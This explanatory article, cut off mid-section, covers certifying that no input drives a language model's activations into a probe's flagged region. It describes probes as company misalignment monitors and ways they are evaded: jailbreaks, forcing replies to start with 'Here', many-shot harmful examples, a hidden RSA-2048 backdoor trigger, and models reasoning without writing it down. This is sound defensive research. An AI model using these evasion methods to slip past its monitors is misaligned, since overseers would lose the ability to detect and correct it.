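# Certifying that no input can drive a model's activations into a flagged concept region

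## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

When a large language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Some activations carry information about concepts people recognise, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is honest. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect such concepts from the activations. A probe divides the space of possible activations into the flagged region, which stands for the concept, and the rest. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input from a stated set can bring the model's activations into the flagged region.

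The methods for producing such proofs come from neural network verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers prove statements about everything a network can compute. Much of the motive comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. AI companies already use probes to monitor their models, and their evidence about the probes' reliability comes from tests.

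### From a prompt to a probe score

Suppose a company runs a chat model and has trained a probe to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A user types "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then gives each token an embedding, a starting vector whose values were fixed during training. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) built the harm probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* on LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model whose embeddings have 4,096 entries each.

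The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) adds to twice. Attention makes the first addition, which moves information between positions. At the position of "knife", it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted average of vectors derived from all of them. The weights come from softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A small network called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, makes the second addition and handles each position separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe each MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The prompt therefore changes how much of that vector is added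 but not its direction.

Most models apply layer normalization before each of these steps. The classic version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result by learned factors. Many recent models leave out the subtraction. These details matter for verification because attention multiplies input-dependent numbers together and normalization divides by an input-dependent number, and both operations are hard to bound.

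By the last token of the knife question, attention has had the chance to bring in information from every earlier word. The resulting vector is still unreadable to a person. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A probe has a much smaller job, since it returns one score for one concept. A linear probe computes that score as

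s(h) = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that activations from prompts labelled harmful score high and the others low. The company then picks a threshold τ, and the probe flags any activation that scores above it.

Someone also has to choose which positions the probe reads. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compare four options: the average over all positions, the maximum, the last token alone, and a softmax-weighted average. A proof has to bound one activation vector for a last-token probe, but the mean of many for an averaging probe. The running example uses the last token.

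### The claim as a formula

Write X for the input set, meaning the inputs that the certificate covers, and R for the flagged region. Let h(x) be the activation at a chosen layer l and position t when the model reads input x. The claim is then:

for every x in X, h(x) lies outside R.

The claim can also be stated geometrically. The reachable set is the set of all activations that inputs in X can produce at that layer and position. The claim holds exactly when the reachable set and R have no point in common.

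For a linear probe, R is the set of activations h whose score, w · h + b, is greater than τ. The claim is therefore true if the highest score that any input in X can produce is at most τ. Most of the work of verification is finding a reliable upper bound on that highest score. Other kinds of probes define regions with different shapes, which can be harder to handle.

The choice of X has to suit R. A probe for harmful requests should fire on harmful requests, so the claim that no prompt enters R would be false for any working probe. In the running example, X might contain the knife question and every version of it that swaps words for listed synonyms. A certificate would then show that none of these rewordings of a harmless question triggers the probe. Claims over all prompts make more sense for something the model should never show, such as an intention to deceive its user.

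A company worried about people evading its monitor would reverse the claim. It would let X be the rewordings of a harmful request and R be the *unflagged* side of the threshold, and would then have to prove that the lowest score over X stays above τ. The mathematics is the same with a minimum in place of a maximum, but the two certificates protect against opposite errors, so a reader should check which kind a given certificate is.

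### Testing, proof and the undecided case

The usual way to test the claim is to run the model on many inputs from X and check the scores. A single score above the threshold disproves the claim, but finding none shows only that the claim holds for the inputs tested. Input sets for language models are also enormous, with 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calculates how likely a model is to fail in use after passing every test. He assumes that the model has the same chance of misbehaving at each use, that uses are independent, and that before testing every value of that chance is equally likely. If the model has behaved well m times, the probability of at least one failure in the next n uses is n / (m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the risk is about one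 in a thousand over the next thousand uses and about one half over the next million. Under these assumptions, testing is reassuring only while the tests far outnumber the uses, which is hard to achieve for a product with many users.

The assumption that tests resemble actual use is the weaker part of the argument. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a public factoring challenge. No factorisation was known when Hubinger wrote. A tester would have to factor the number to find the bad input, whereas the model only has to multiply two numbers and check whether the result is RSA-2048. If someone later published the factors, the trigger could appear in ordinary text, and earlier tests would have given no warning, however many the model had passed.

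A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, computes an over-approximation of the reachable set rather than running inputs one at a time. The over-approximation is a simpler set that contains every reachable point and may also contain unreachable ones. If it does not overlap R, no reachable activation lies in R, and the verifier reports the claim as proved. If a search finds an input whose activation lies in R, the claim is false and the verifier returns that input. If the over-approximation overlaps R but no such input has been found, the result is undecided.

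A two-dimensional example shows how a true claim can end up undecided. Suppose an activation has only two entries, h₁ and h₂, which range from 0 to 1 and are always equal because both depend on the same feature of the prompt. The reachable set is then the diagonal of a square, from the bottom left corner to the top right. Let the probe's score be h₁ − h₂ and the threshold 0.6, so that the flagged region within the square is a small triangle at the bottom right. Every reachable activation scores exactly 0, so the diagonal never enters the triangle and the claim is true. Now suppose the verifier keeps only a separate range for each entry, from 0 to 1. Its over-approximation is the entire square, including the bottom right corner, which scores 1. No input produces that corner, but the verifier cannot rule it out from the two ranges, so it leaves the claim undecided.

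We can still prove the claim by splitting the inputs into those that give values from 0 to 0.5 and those that give values from 0.5 to 1, then computing ranges for each group. The over-approximation shrinks to two smaller squares along the diagonal. The highest score in either square is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the claim is proved. The split tightens the bound without changing the model or the probe. An undecided result is therefore little evidence about whether the claim is true, since a loose bound and a real violation can both produce it.

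A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. The verifier that drew the single large square is sound but incomplete. One that kept dividing the inputs until it reached an answer could be complete, but the computation it needs may grow enormously. When a language model's prompts have a maximum length, trying every prompt is a crude but complete method, though 10⁵⁰ prompts are too many to try.

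A safety argument needs a sound verifier. In the earlier RSA-2048 example, if the trigger drives the model's activations into R, a sound verifier would never return "proved", however well the trigger was hidden. It would most likely return "undecided", because it would have little chance of finding the factors. Passing every test does not give the same guarantee.

### Probes as monitors

Interest in such proofs has grown because AI companies now use probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and further stages that end in a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents*, a LessWrong post, OpenAI's classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass on whatever looks concerning. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a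 research digest, describes similar arrangements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where probes that need little compute screen the traffic first and send suspicious cases to a larger model.

One reason to read activations is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. Lindsey expects monitors that read only a model's text to miss more as this ability improves, and considers tools that read activations increasingly urgent. But Lindsey also judges that Anthropic's tools for translating activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is more credible because the team has good reason to want the tools to work,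 but it does not apply directly to probes, which are less ambitious and can fail in fewer ways.

The evidence for probes proper is their scores on sets of examples. Khatri and colleagues trained probes on the last-token activation at the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B and tested them on three labelled datasets. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the probe flags). F1 was 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on Beavertails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. These are respectable scores for a classifier with 12.6 million parameters, and on AEGIS 2.0 it beat guard models several hundred times its size. But recall was 81% on both Beavertails and AEGIS 2.0, so the probes missed about 19 of every 100 harmful examples in those datasets.

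The 99% comes only from the plain requests in WildJailbreak. The dataset also contains adversarial requests, which people have disguised to get past a model's safety training, but Khatri and colleagues left robustness against adversaries to future work. They argue that an outside attacker is at a disadvantage because the attacker cannot see the activations that the probe reads. That seems too hopeful, because the prompt determines the activations, and an attacker who can try many prompts and notice which get through can search for a gap without seeing the activations. Google DeepMind's experience supports this doubt. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that known jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method the company tried for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

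A certificate would not help with the 19 in 100 examples that the probe misses, because testing has already shown that each is a counterexample to any claim that the probe catches everything in its dataset. Proof is worth the effort on input sets where testing has found no failures and someone has a reason to search harder than the testers did. It may also be useful where examples are too scarce for testing to be informative. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples because they expect verified cases of serious misbehaviour to be rare, and they caution that success at spotting spam does not guarantee success with "novel, complex misalignment". The UK's AI Security Institute writes more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that many of the techniques are new, and that their efficacy and limits "are poorly understood".

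### Two origins

Neural network verification took its modern form around 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for proving properties of networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units pass their input and which output zero, the whole network becomes a linear function that standard methods can handle, but the number of combinations doubles with every unit. Reluplex delayed splitting into cases for as long as it could, which let it handle networks of 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property that Katz and colleagues checked was that a particular output score stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The claim for a linear probe has the same form: for every input in a set, a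 score stays under a threshold. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case, and many later tools give up completeness for speed. Aircraft engineers could also write what they wanted as inequalities on a few physical quantities. No one can write such an inequality for harmful intent in terms of words, but a probe supplies one in terms of activations, which a verifier can take as input.

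The alignment proposal started with an overseer's judgment instead of a formula. Christiano suggested training an adversary to find inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably according to an overseer, and then penalising the model for that behaviour. "Unacceptable" here excludes honest mistakes and covers things like deception. Since some bad inputs are too hard to construct, Christiano relaxed the adversary's task so that it need only *describe* a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. For the scheme to work, it must be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a bad one if any exists. These conditions conflict much as tightness and simplicity do in an over-approximation. If the adversary may describe anything, it can describe situations that would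 corrupt any model but could never arise, just as the large square contained a corner that no prompt could reach. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* deals with this by weighting each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up in deployment, which yields an estimated probability of failure rather than a certificate that failure is impossible. An activation vector can also serve as a pseudo-input. The adversary then proposes an internal state directly, without finding a prompt that leads to it. If a set contains all the reachable states and none of its states is unacceptable, no prompt can produce an unacceptable state. A verifier makes the same argument with a fixed region R in place of the overseer's verdict.

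## Turning a probe into a region a verifier can check

A verifier accepts queries only in a formal language, so someone has to write the probe as inequalities before a proof can start. The usual language is VNN-LIB, which many verifiers support and use in an annual competition. A query declares variables for a network's inputs and outputs and lists conditions on them. The verifier either finds an input that meets every condition or reports that the query is unsatisfiable, meaning no such input exists.

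The goal is to prove that *every* input in X keeps the activation outside R, but a verifier query checks whether *some* input meets a condition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that whoever writes the specification must therefore negate the claim by hand. The query becomes "find an x in X whose activation lies in R", and the answer "unsatisfiable" is the certificate. Negation also swaps "and" with "or". If R is the region where two probes both fire, an activation is outside R when at least one of them does not fire. Confusing "and" with "or" here can lead to a sound proof of the wrong claim.

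The first version of VNN-LIB could constrain only a network's inputs and final outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to name a hidden value, so a query can directly constrain the activation at the probed layer. Its grammar allows addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or", which is enough for flat and quadratic boundaries. It has no exponential, so anyone whose region needs one has to add layers to the network that compute it.

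The table lists the common regions, roughly from easiest to hardest. Here s₁ to s_K are the scores of K linear probes, each of the form w · h + b, with thresholds τ₁ to τ_K.

| Flagged region | h lies in it when | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space: one linear probe | w · h + b > τ | the maximum of w · h over reachable h is at most τ − b |
| Union of half-spaces: any probe may fire | s_k(h) > τ_k for at least one k | K separate maxima each stay within their thresholds |
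| Polytope: all conditions hold together | s_k(h) > τ_k for every k | at every reachable h, some condition fails |
| Box: each entry of h has a range | l_i ≤ h_i ≤ u_i for every i | at every reachable h, some entry is out of range |
| Ellipsoid: h is near a centre μ | (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ≤ r² | the minimum of the left side over reachable h exceeds r² |
| Neural-network probe g | g(h) > τ | the model with g attached never outputs more than τ |
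| Kernel region: h resembles positive examples more than negative ones | Σ α_i κ(h, h_i) + b > 0 | the maximum of this sum over reachable h is at most 0 |

### Flat boundaries

A half-space needs one maximization, whether researchers fit w by logistic regression or subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Many probes also pass the score s through a sigmoid to turn it into a probability. Because the sigmoid always rises with the score, the verifier can ignore it and replace a 90% cut-off with s > ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

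Some probes that look curved are also half-spaces. Tyagi and Heimersheim test one that compares h with the average positive activation a⁺ and the average negative activation a⁻:

cos(h, a⁺) − cos(h, a⁻)

Both cosines divide by the length of h, which would be awkward to bound, but this shared factor doesn't affect the sign of their difference. The sign depends only on h · (a⁺/‖a⁺‖ − a⁻/‖a⁻‖), so the flagged region is a half-space when the threshold is zero. With any other threshold, the length of h stays in the inequality and the boundary is a cone.

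When several probes detect different forms of a concept, an activation can be flagged if any one of them fires. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models using a region defined this way, with 16 probes at one layer and a token counted as harmful if any probe scores above zero. The benign region, where no probe fires, is a polytope, and the flagged region is everything outside it. To prove that all reachable activations stay inside the polytope, a verifier can check one face at a time by maximizing the corresponding probe's score, which takes 16 maximizations in total. In the non-linear version, the probes take ReLU(Eh + e) as input instead of the activation h. The faces are then flat only in the transformed space, and the verifier has to bound the extra layer as well.

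The problem changes when the polytope itself is the flagged region. Suppose a company flags a request only when a probe for harmful intent and a probe for hacking both score above 0.6. Suppose also that on the reachable set each score ranges from 0 to 1 and the two always add up to 1. Either probe can score above 0.6 on its own, so maximizing each score separately can't prove that no reachable activation is flagged. But if both scored above 0.6, their sum would exceed 1.2, so a single maximization of the sum is enough to prove it.

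The same idea works for any number of conditions. The verifier looks for weights λ_k, none negative and not all zero, such that

Σ λ_k (s_k(h) − τ_k) ≤ 0 for every reachable h.

If some reachable h satisfied every condition, this sum would be positive, so the inequality implies that no such h exists. When the over-approximation is convex, closed and bounded, and does not intersect the polytope, the minimax theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. The true reachable set is usually not convex, so a convex over-approximation may intersect the polytope even though the reachable set does not. The verifier then has to split the inputs and find different weights for each part.

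A box is a polytope with two conditions per entry, or 8,192 for an activation with 4,096 entries. Researchers can make one by recording the range of each entry over a set of examples. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) draw boxes around a safety classifier's activations on toxic text. They first rotate the axes to line up with the main directions in which those activations vary, so that the box fits more tightly. If the over-approximation is a box along the same axes, finding one axis on which the two ranges do not overlap proves the claim.

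### Curved boundaries

Fitting a Gaussian to the activations of positive examples and flagging every point where the density is above a chosen level gives an ellipsoid. The matrix Σ is the covariance of those activations, so the region stretches furthest in the directions where they vary most. The verifier must find the reachable point nearest to the centre, in the distance that Σ defines, and show that it lies outside the ellipsoid. Over a convex over-approximation of the reachable set, this is a standard convex problem. To prove instead that every reachable activation stays inside the ellipsoid, the verifier must find the farthest point, which is hard in general even over a box.

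Most early verifiers could not handle such regions. According to *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), most earlier work assumed that the property to prove was a linear inequality. The paper's method also handles properties whose possible values can be efficiently enclosed in a convex set. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) uses an ellipsoid as the set of inputs. It replaces each ReLU with quadratic constraints that the unit's input and output satisfy, then checks whether the network maps the whole ellipsoid into a safe set.

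A simple neural-network probe computes A₁ · ReLU(A₂h), where A₁ and A₂ are learned matrices. The verifier attaches the probe to the model at the probed layer and treats the two as one network whose only output is the score. It then has to prove that this output never exceeds τ. It doesn't need a description of the region's shape in activation space, which can be a union of up to 2^m polytopes, one for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs among the probe's m units.

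It is better to bound the model and probe together, because this can keep some of the relations between the entries of h. Computing a box around the reachable activations first and then bounding the probe over that box is sound, but it discards all of those relations, which is why the true claim about the diagonal was left undecided. The same advice applies to the probes that Tyagi and Heimersheim build on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. These probes are linear in 1,024 selected features but not in h.

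Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, use kernels because a concept's examples may sit in several separate clusters. Their illustration is an image classifier that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras with flat boundaries. Stripes occur in tigers and zebras, and no flat boundary need separate those two classes from the others. They therefore compare how densely positive and negative examples surround h:

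ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, h_i⁺) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, h_i⁻)

The kernel κ measures similarity and typically shrinks with distance, as exp(−γ‖h − h_i‖²) does. A support vector classifier learns a weight for each example, which gives the formula in the table. Many of these weights are zero.

With 200 examples on each side, this classifier was substantially more accurate than a linear one on networks that classify digits, heartbeats and birds. The advantage was greatest in late layers, and Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to those layers having fewer dimensions relative to the number of examples. If they are right, there is less reason to expect a large gain in a language model, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

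The sum is also hard for a verifier to bound tightly. It has up to 400 terms, each depending on the distance from h to one example. Bounding each term separately treats h as if it were simultaneously as close as possible to every positive example and as far as possible from every negative one. No single activation can do that, so the bound may be far above the true maximum.

### Probes that read the whole sequence

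The last-token probe of the running example is the easiest to verify, but it may not be the best one to deploy. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The last-token version consistently performed poorly, and the best versions pooled information from every token, using a plain mean or a weighted average.

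The mean of linear scores is linear in the stacked activations from all positions, so the verifier has to solve one maximization over the whole stack. It could instead bound each position separately and average the bounds, but this treats every position as if it could reach its highest score on the same prompt. The mean divides by the number of tokens, so prompts of different lengths need separate queries.

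If the probe takes the maximum score over positions, it fires when any position scores above τ. The flagged region is then a union of half-spaces, one per position, and the verifier solves one maximization for each. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on benign prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, so even this simple region can require hundreds of thousands of maximizations. Taking the highest average over a sliding window of tokens, or the highest value of a running average, also gives a union of half-spaces, because each average is a fixed linear combination of scores.

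Attention probes choose their weights from the activations themselves. Write y_j for the activation at position j, usually after a small MLP, and q and v for two learned vectors. The score is

Σ_j exp(q · y_j) (v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

The denominator is always positive, so we can remove the division. The score exceeds τ exactly when Σ_j exp(q · y_j) (v · y_j − τ) is positive. The verifier still has to bound the exponentials and products.

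A verifier can also bound the attention score with less computation. A weighted average is never larger than its largest item, so if v · y_j is at most τ at every position, the attention score is too. Many probes add up several such averages, called heads, and the sum of the heads' maximums is an upper bound on their score. Kramár and colleagues test this sum as a separate probe called MultiMax. A proof that the MultiMax score stays below τ therefore also proves that the score of an attention probe with the same learned vectors stays below τ.

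Their measurements suggest how loose the shortcut's bound is. An attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts. When they trained with attention but scored with MultiMax, the probe flagged 44% of them, even though they chose a separate threshold for each version. On those prompts the bound would fail at that threshold even without a verifier. However, the attention probe also missed 88% of attacks placed in long prompts. The design they selected takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It missed only 3% of those attacks, but a verifier would have to bound a softmax in every window.

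Recurrent probes are even harder for a verifier to handle. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one with about 350,000 parameters that updates an internal state at every token and compares each new score with a threshold. A verifier would have to bound that state through the whole conversation, and the error from each step would feed into the next. Among the existing designs they compare, the probes from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both begin with an MLP and pool by attention. Developers are choosing probes for accuracy and speed, and their designs are moving away from the half-space that verifiers handle best.

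### Choosing the threshold

Raising τ shrinks the flagged region, which makes it easier to prove that no harmless rewording enters it, but also lets more harmful requests through. If a probe gives a single score and the verifier shows that no rewording of the knife question scores above U, the certificate holds for every threshold from U upwards. Suppose U is 3.5 and the company uses 2.2, the 90% cut-off from earlier. The company could get its certificate by raising its threshold to 3.5 (a probability of about 97%), but the certificate would not apply if it kept using 2.2. To estimate the effect of the change, it can count how many known harmful requests score between the two thresholds.

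The reverse claim, that the probe catches every rewording of a harmful request, requires a low enough threshold. If L is a proven lower bound on the scores of all those rewordings, any threshold below L works. To hold both certificates, the company needs a threshold τ with U ≤ τ < L. Loose bounds raise U and lower L, so there may be no such threshold even when the true scores are well separated.

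Developers currently set thresholds without considering formal verification. Kramár and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions. Alfano and colleagues choose the threshold that flags at most 1% or 5% of benign conversations in a validation set. On a separate benchmark of single requests, their probe caught 68% of harmful requests at the 1% setting and 79% at the 5% setting. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases with 1% false positives. Raising an already strict threshold to obtain a certificate would cause a probe to miss more of these cases.

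With a two-stage monitor, U and L no longer have to fall on either side of a single threshold. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds and send requests that score between them to a larger model. The company could then prove that harmless rewordings stay below the upper threshold, so the probe never blocks them by itself, and that harmful ones stay above the lower threshold, so the probe never allows them by itself. The proof would not cover the larger model's decisions on the requests in between.

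### Specifications written in concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, made an early attempt to verify claims about concepts. They worked with image classifiers and wrote properties such as "if the model predicts *truck*, then *wheels* is stronger than *ears*". They defined the concepts using CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The direction for *wheels* is the average embedding of many captions that mention wheels, and a concept's strength is the cosine between its direction and the image's embedding. Comparing two concepts cancels the length of the image embedding, as in the cosine probe, so each comparison defines a half-space. It also avoids having to choose a threshold for *wheels*.

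The classifier they checked, ResNet18, has its own embedding space, so they learned a linear map with an offset from that space into CLIP's. On test images the map explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, so the concept scores only approximate what ResNet18 represents. A violation is an embedding that the last layer classifies as *truck* over nine other classes while *ears* scores higher than *wheels*. With the map, all these conditions are linear, so the set of violations is a polytope. An off-the-shelf solver took a few seconds to check each property.

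Mangal and colleagues considered proving the properties for all inputs but decided against it, because most arrays of pixels are not meaningful images and attempts to verify the model on them usually fail without producing a useful counterexample. They would have preferred to cover only realistic images, but nobody knows how to describe that set exactly, so they used boxes in embedding space. One version took the range of each of the 512 embedding entries over all images that ResNet18 classified as trucks, and another used only the correctly classified ones. A third divided the images into groups with similar patterns of neuron activity, which gave 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

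They tested only properties that held for more than 95% of training images. Smaller boxes generally gave smaller violations, but every property held in only three boxes, each containing a single point. For CLIP itself, they centred boxes on the average embedding of each class. The solver found a counterexample to every property, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction.

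These results are hard to interpret because the proofs leave out the part of the network that turns an image into an embedding. A box may contain combinations of entries that no image produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to any image. A successful proof covers every image whose embedding falls in the box, and a program could check that condition while the model runs, but the proof doesn't identify those images in advance. Mangal and colleagues prove that a claim about the whole model on a set of images is equivalent to a claim about its last layers on the embeddings of those images. Applying that result to a chosen set of images still requires bounding their embeddings, a computationally demanding step that using boxes avoids.

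Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, search real inputs for a counterexample instead of seeking a proof. They attach linear probes to a trained image classifier and state rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". The search makes small changes to an image until both probes fire and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. So that ordinary attack methods can run this search, they replace "and" with a smooth or piecewise smooth function, such as the product of the two probabilities. They can place the probes at different layers, which they consider an advantage over Mangal and colleagues' single embedding space, since simple visual features may be clearest early in the network. They also doubt that similarity in CLIP can reliably distinguish a circle from an octagon.

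Their paper offers proofs but no experiments. It shows that the outputs that count as a successful attack are a subset of those for an ordinary attack on the class label, and it suggests that the narrower search will be more efficient. That does not follow, because a smaller set of outputs can also be harder to reach. A counterexample to such a rule would at least be an actual image, while a point in one of Mangal and colleagues' boxes might not be.

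## Choosing which inputs the claim covers

A certificate covers only the inputs in X. If X is too small, an attacker can use an input outside it. An X that is too large may contain inputs that nobody can send, and the claim is false if even one of them drives the activations into R. The table lists the usual choices for X, starting with sets of real text.

| Input set | What it contains | What an attacker can still do |
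|---|---|---|
| Every prompt up to K tokens | all token sequences of that length or shorter | write a longer prompt, or tamper with the activations |
| Listed word substitutions | one prompt with some words swapped for listed alternatives | use an unlisted word, misspell, reorder or add text |
| Paraphrase set | rewordings that people or a model have produced | write a rewording that is not in the set |
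| Ball around a prompt's embeddings | all vectors within a distance ε of the prompt's token embeddings | swap in any word whose embedding lies outside the ball |
| All continuous embeddings | any vector at each of K positions | use more positions, or tamper with later layers |

### Sets of real prompts

GPT-2, an early open language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of exactly ten tokens. Shorter prompts add only about one in 50,000 to the total. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but a certificate that left gibberish out of X would miss some attacks, because programs that search for attacks often return strings that read as gibberish.

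Even a proof over all 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts would not cover an attacker's longer prompts. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) put examples of a model complying with harmful requests before a new harmful request. A small Llama chat model still refused after a few examples but often complied after 32 or 64, which take up far more than ten tokens.

The length limit also has to count everything the model reads, including the company's own instructions, the earlier conversation and the reply so far. Mishra and colleagues forced several chat models to begin their replies with the word "Here". On 572 harmful requests, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered rose from 4% to 93%, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. Some services let customers write the start of the reply, and a claim that covers only the user's message would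 not apply to those services.

Word substitutions give a much smaller set. If three words of the knife question have four listed synonyms each, there are 5³ = 125 versions, and the company can run them all without a verifier. Proof becomes useful for longer texts, because a request with 40 replaceable words, each with four synonyms, has about 10²⁸ versions. Synonyms can split into different numbers of tokens, which moves every later word to a new position. The verifier then needs either a separate query for each length or a list restricted to swaps that keep the length fixed.

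The list can include edits that change a sentence's meaning. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and note that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence implies another. Their own automatic edits include adding a negation, but they turned this off for medical questions because it would change "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee".

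Paraphrases cover more of the ways people actually write, but nobody can list every way to reword a question. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open chat model, to rephrase each sentence five times. One of their two datasets contains variations on "Are you a robot?", which matter because some laws require a chatbot to admit that it is one. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity.

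To see how common such mistakes are, two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences from several kinds of edit. One judged that about 88% of the alterations kept the original label and the other about 85%, but they often disagreed about which ones. If a paraphrase turns a harmless request into a harmful one, either the harm probe fires and the company's claim is false, or the verifier proves that a harmful request goes unflagged.

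Formal verification also adds little for a finite list of paraphrases, since the company could run the model on each one. A proof is useful only if it covers rewordings that nobody has written down, and the usual way to cover them is to draw a region around the paraphrases' embeddings.

### Balls and boxes around embeddings

Early verification work focused on images, where slightly changing every pixel gives another image. Researchers extended the idea to text by letting each embedding move by up to ε in any direction, but only a few vectors in the resulting ball correspond to tokens or sentences. Although any sentence can be mapped to a vector, most vectors do not map back to a sentence, a problem Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap.

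In a language model, a small enough ball around a prompt's token embeddings contains no other token's embedding. A certificate for such a ball covers infinitely many vectors but only one prompt, and running the model once on that prompt would show whether its activations enter the flagged region. Enlarging the ball until it contains other tokens may not help much, because the nearest tokens need not be synonyms and the certificate must also hold for all the vectors between them.

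Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off on small classifiers. They used an existing encoder to turn each sentence into a vector, which they reduced to 30 numbers. A two-layer network classified the result, for example by whether the sentence was a question about the chatbot's identity. They drew a cube around each sentence of the target class, allowing every number to change by up to ε, and used a verifier to try to prove that the network gave the same answer throughout the cube. They also generated many altered versions of the sentences and counted how many fell inside the cubes.

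With ε = 0.005, the verifier proved up to 99.6% of the cubes, but a cube this small might contain only the sentence at its centre. With ε = 0.05, the cubes contained up to 48% of the new sentences, but the verifier proved at most about 5% of the cubes. Judging only by the share proved would favour the smaller cubes, an outcome Casadio and colleagues call "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

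Boxes built from edited sentences did better. Each is the smallest box around the embeddings of a sentence and several edited versions of it, with the axes rotated to fit those points. Boxes from word-level edits contained about 48% of the new sentences, roughly as many as the larger cubes did. The same verifier verified up to 50% of the boxes of one kind, and a complete verifier verified up to 67%. Training the network on difficult points inside the boxes raised the best figure to 83% on medical questions. These results are encouraging, but the new sentences came from automatic edits much like those used to build the boxes, so a person trying to avoid the boxes would probably succeed more often than the 48% suggests.

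The proofs also start from the sentence vector, so they don't cover the encoder, just as Mangal and colleagues' boxes didn't cover the first part of the image classifier. A proof that starts from a language model's token embeddings covers the whole computation up to the probe.

Suppose X, the set of inputs the claim covers, is the set of listed synonym swaps. At each position, the verifier can draw a box around the embeddings of the allowed words, which covers every combination of swaps at once. The box over-approximates X because it also contains points that match no allowed word. A bad score at one of those points leaves the claim about X undecided, but it would be a counterexample if the claim were about the box itself.

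### If any embedding is allowed

The largest input set in the table lets the attacker put any vector at each position. A certificate for it would cover every prompt of that length, whatever the vocabulary. But most such claims are false, because the standard transformer layer is surjective, meaning that every possible output comes from some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove this in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*.

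Let f be attention or an MLP, and let LN be the layer normalization before it. The step then turns a residual-stream vector x into

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

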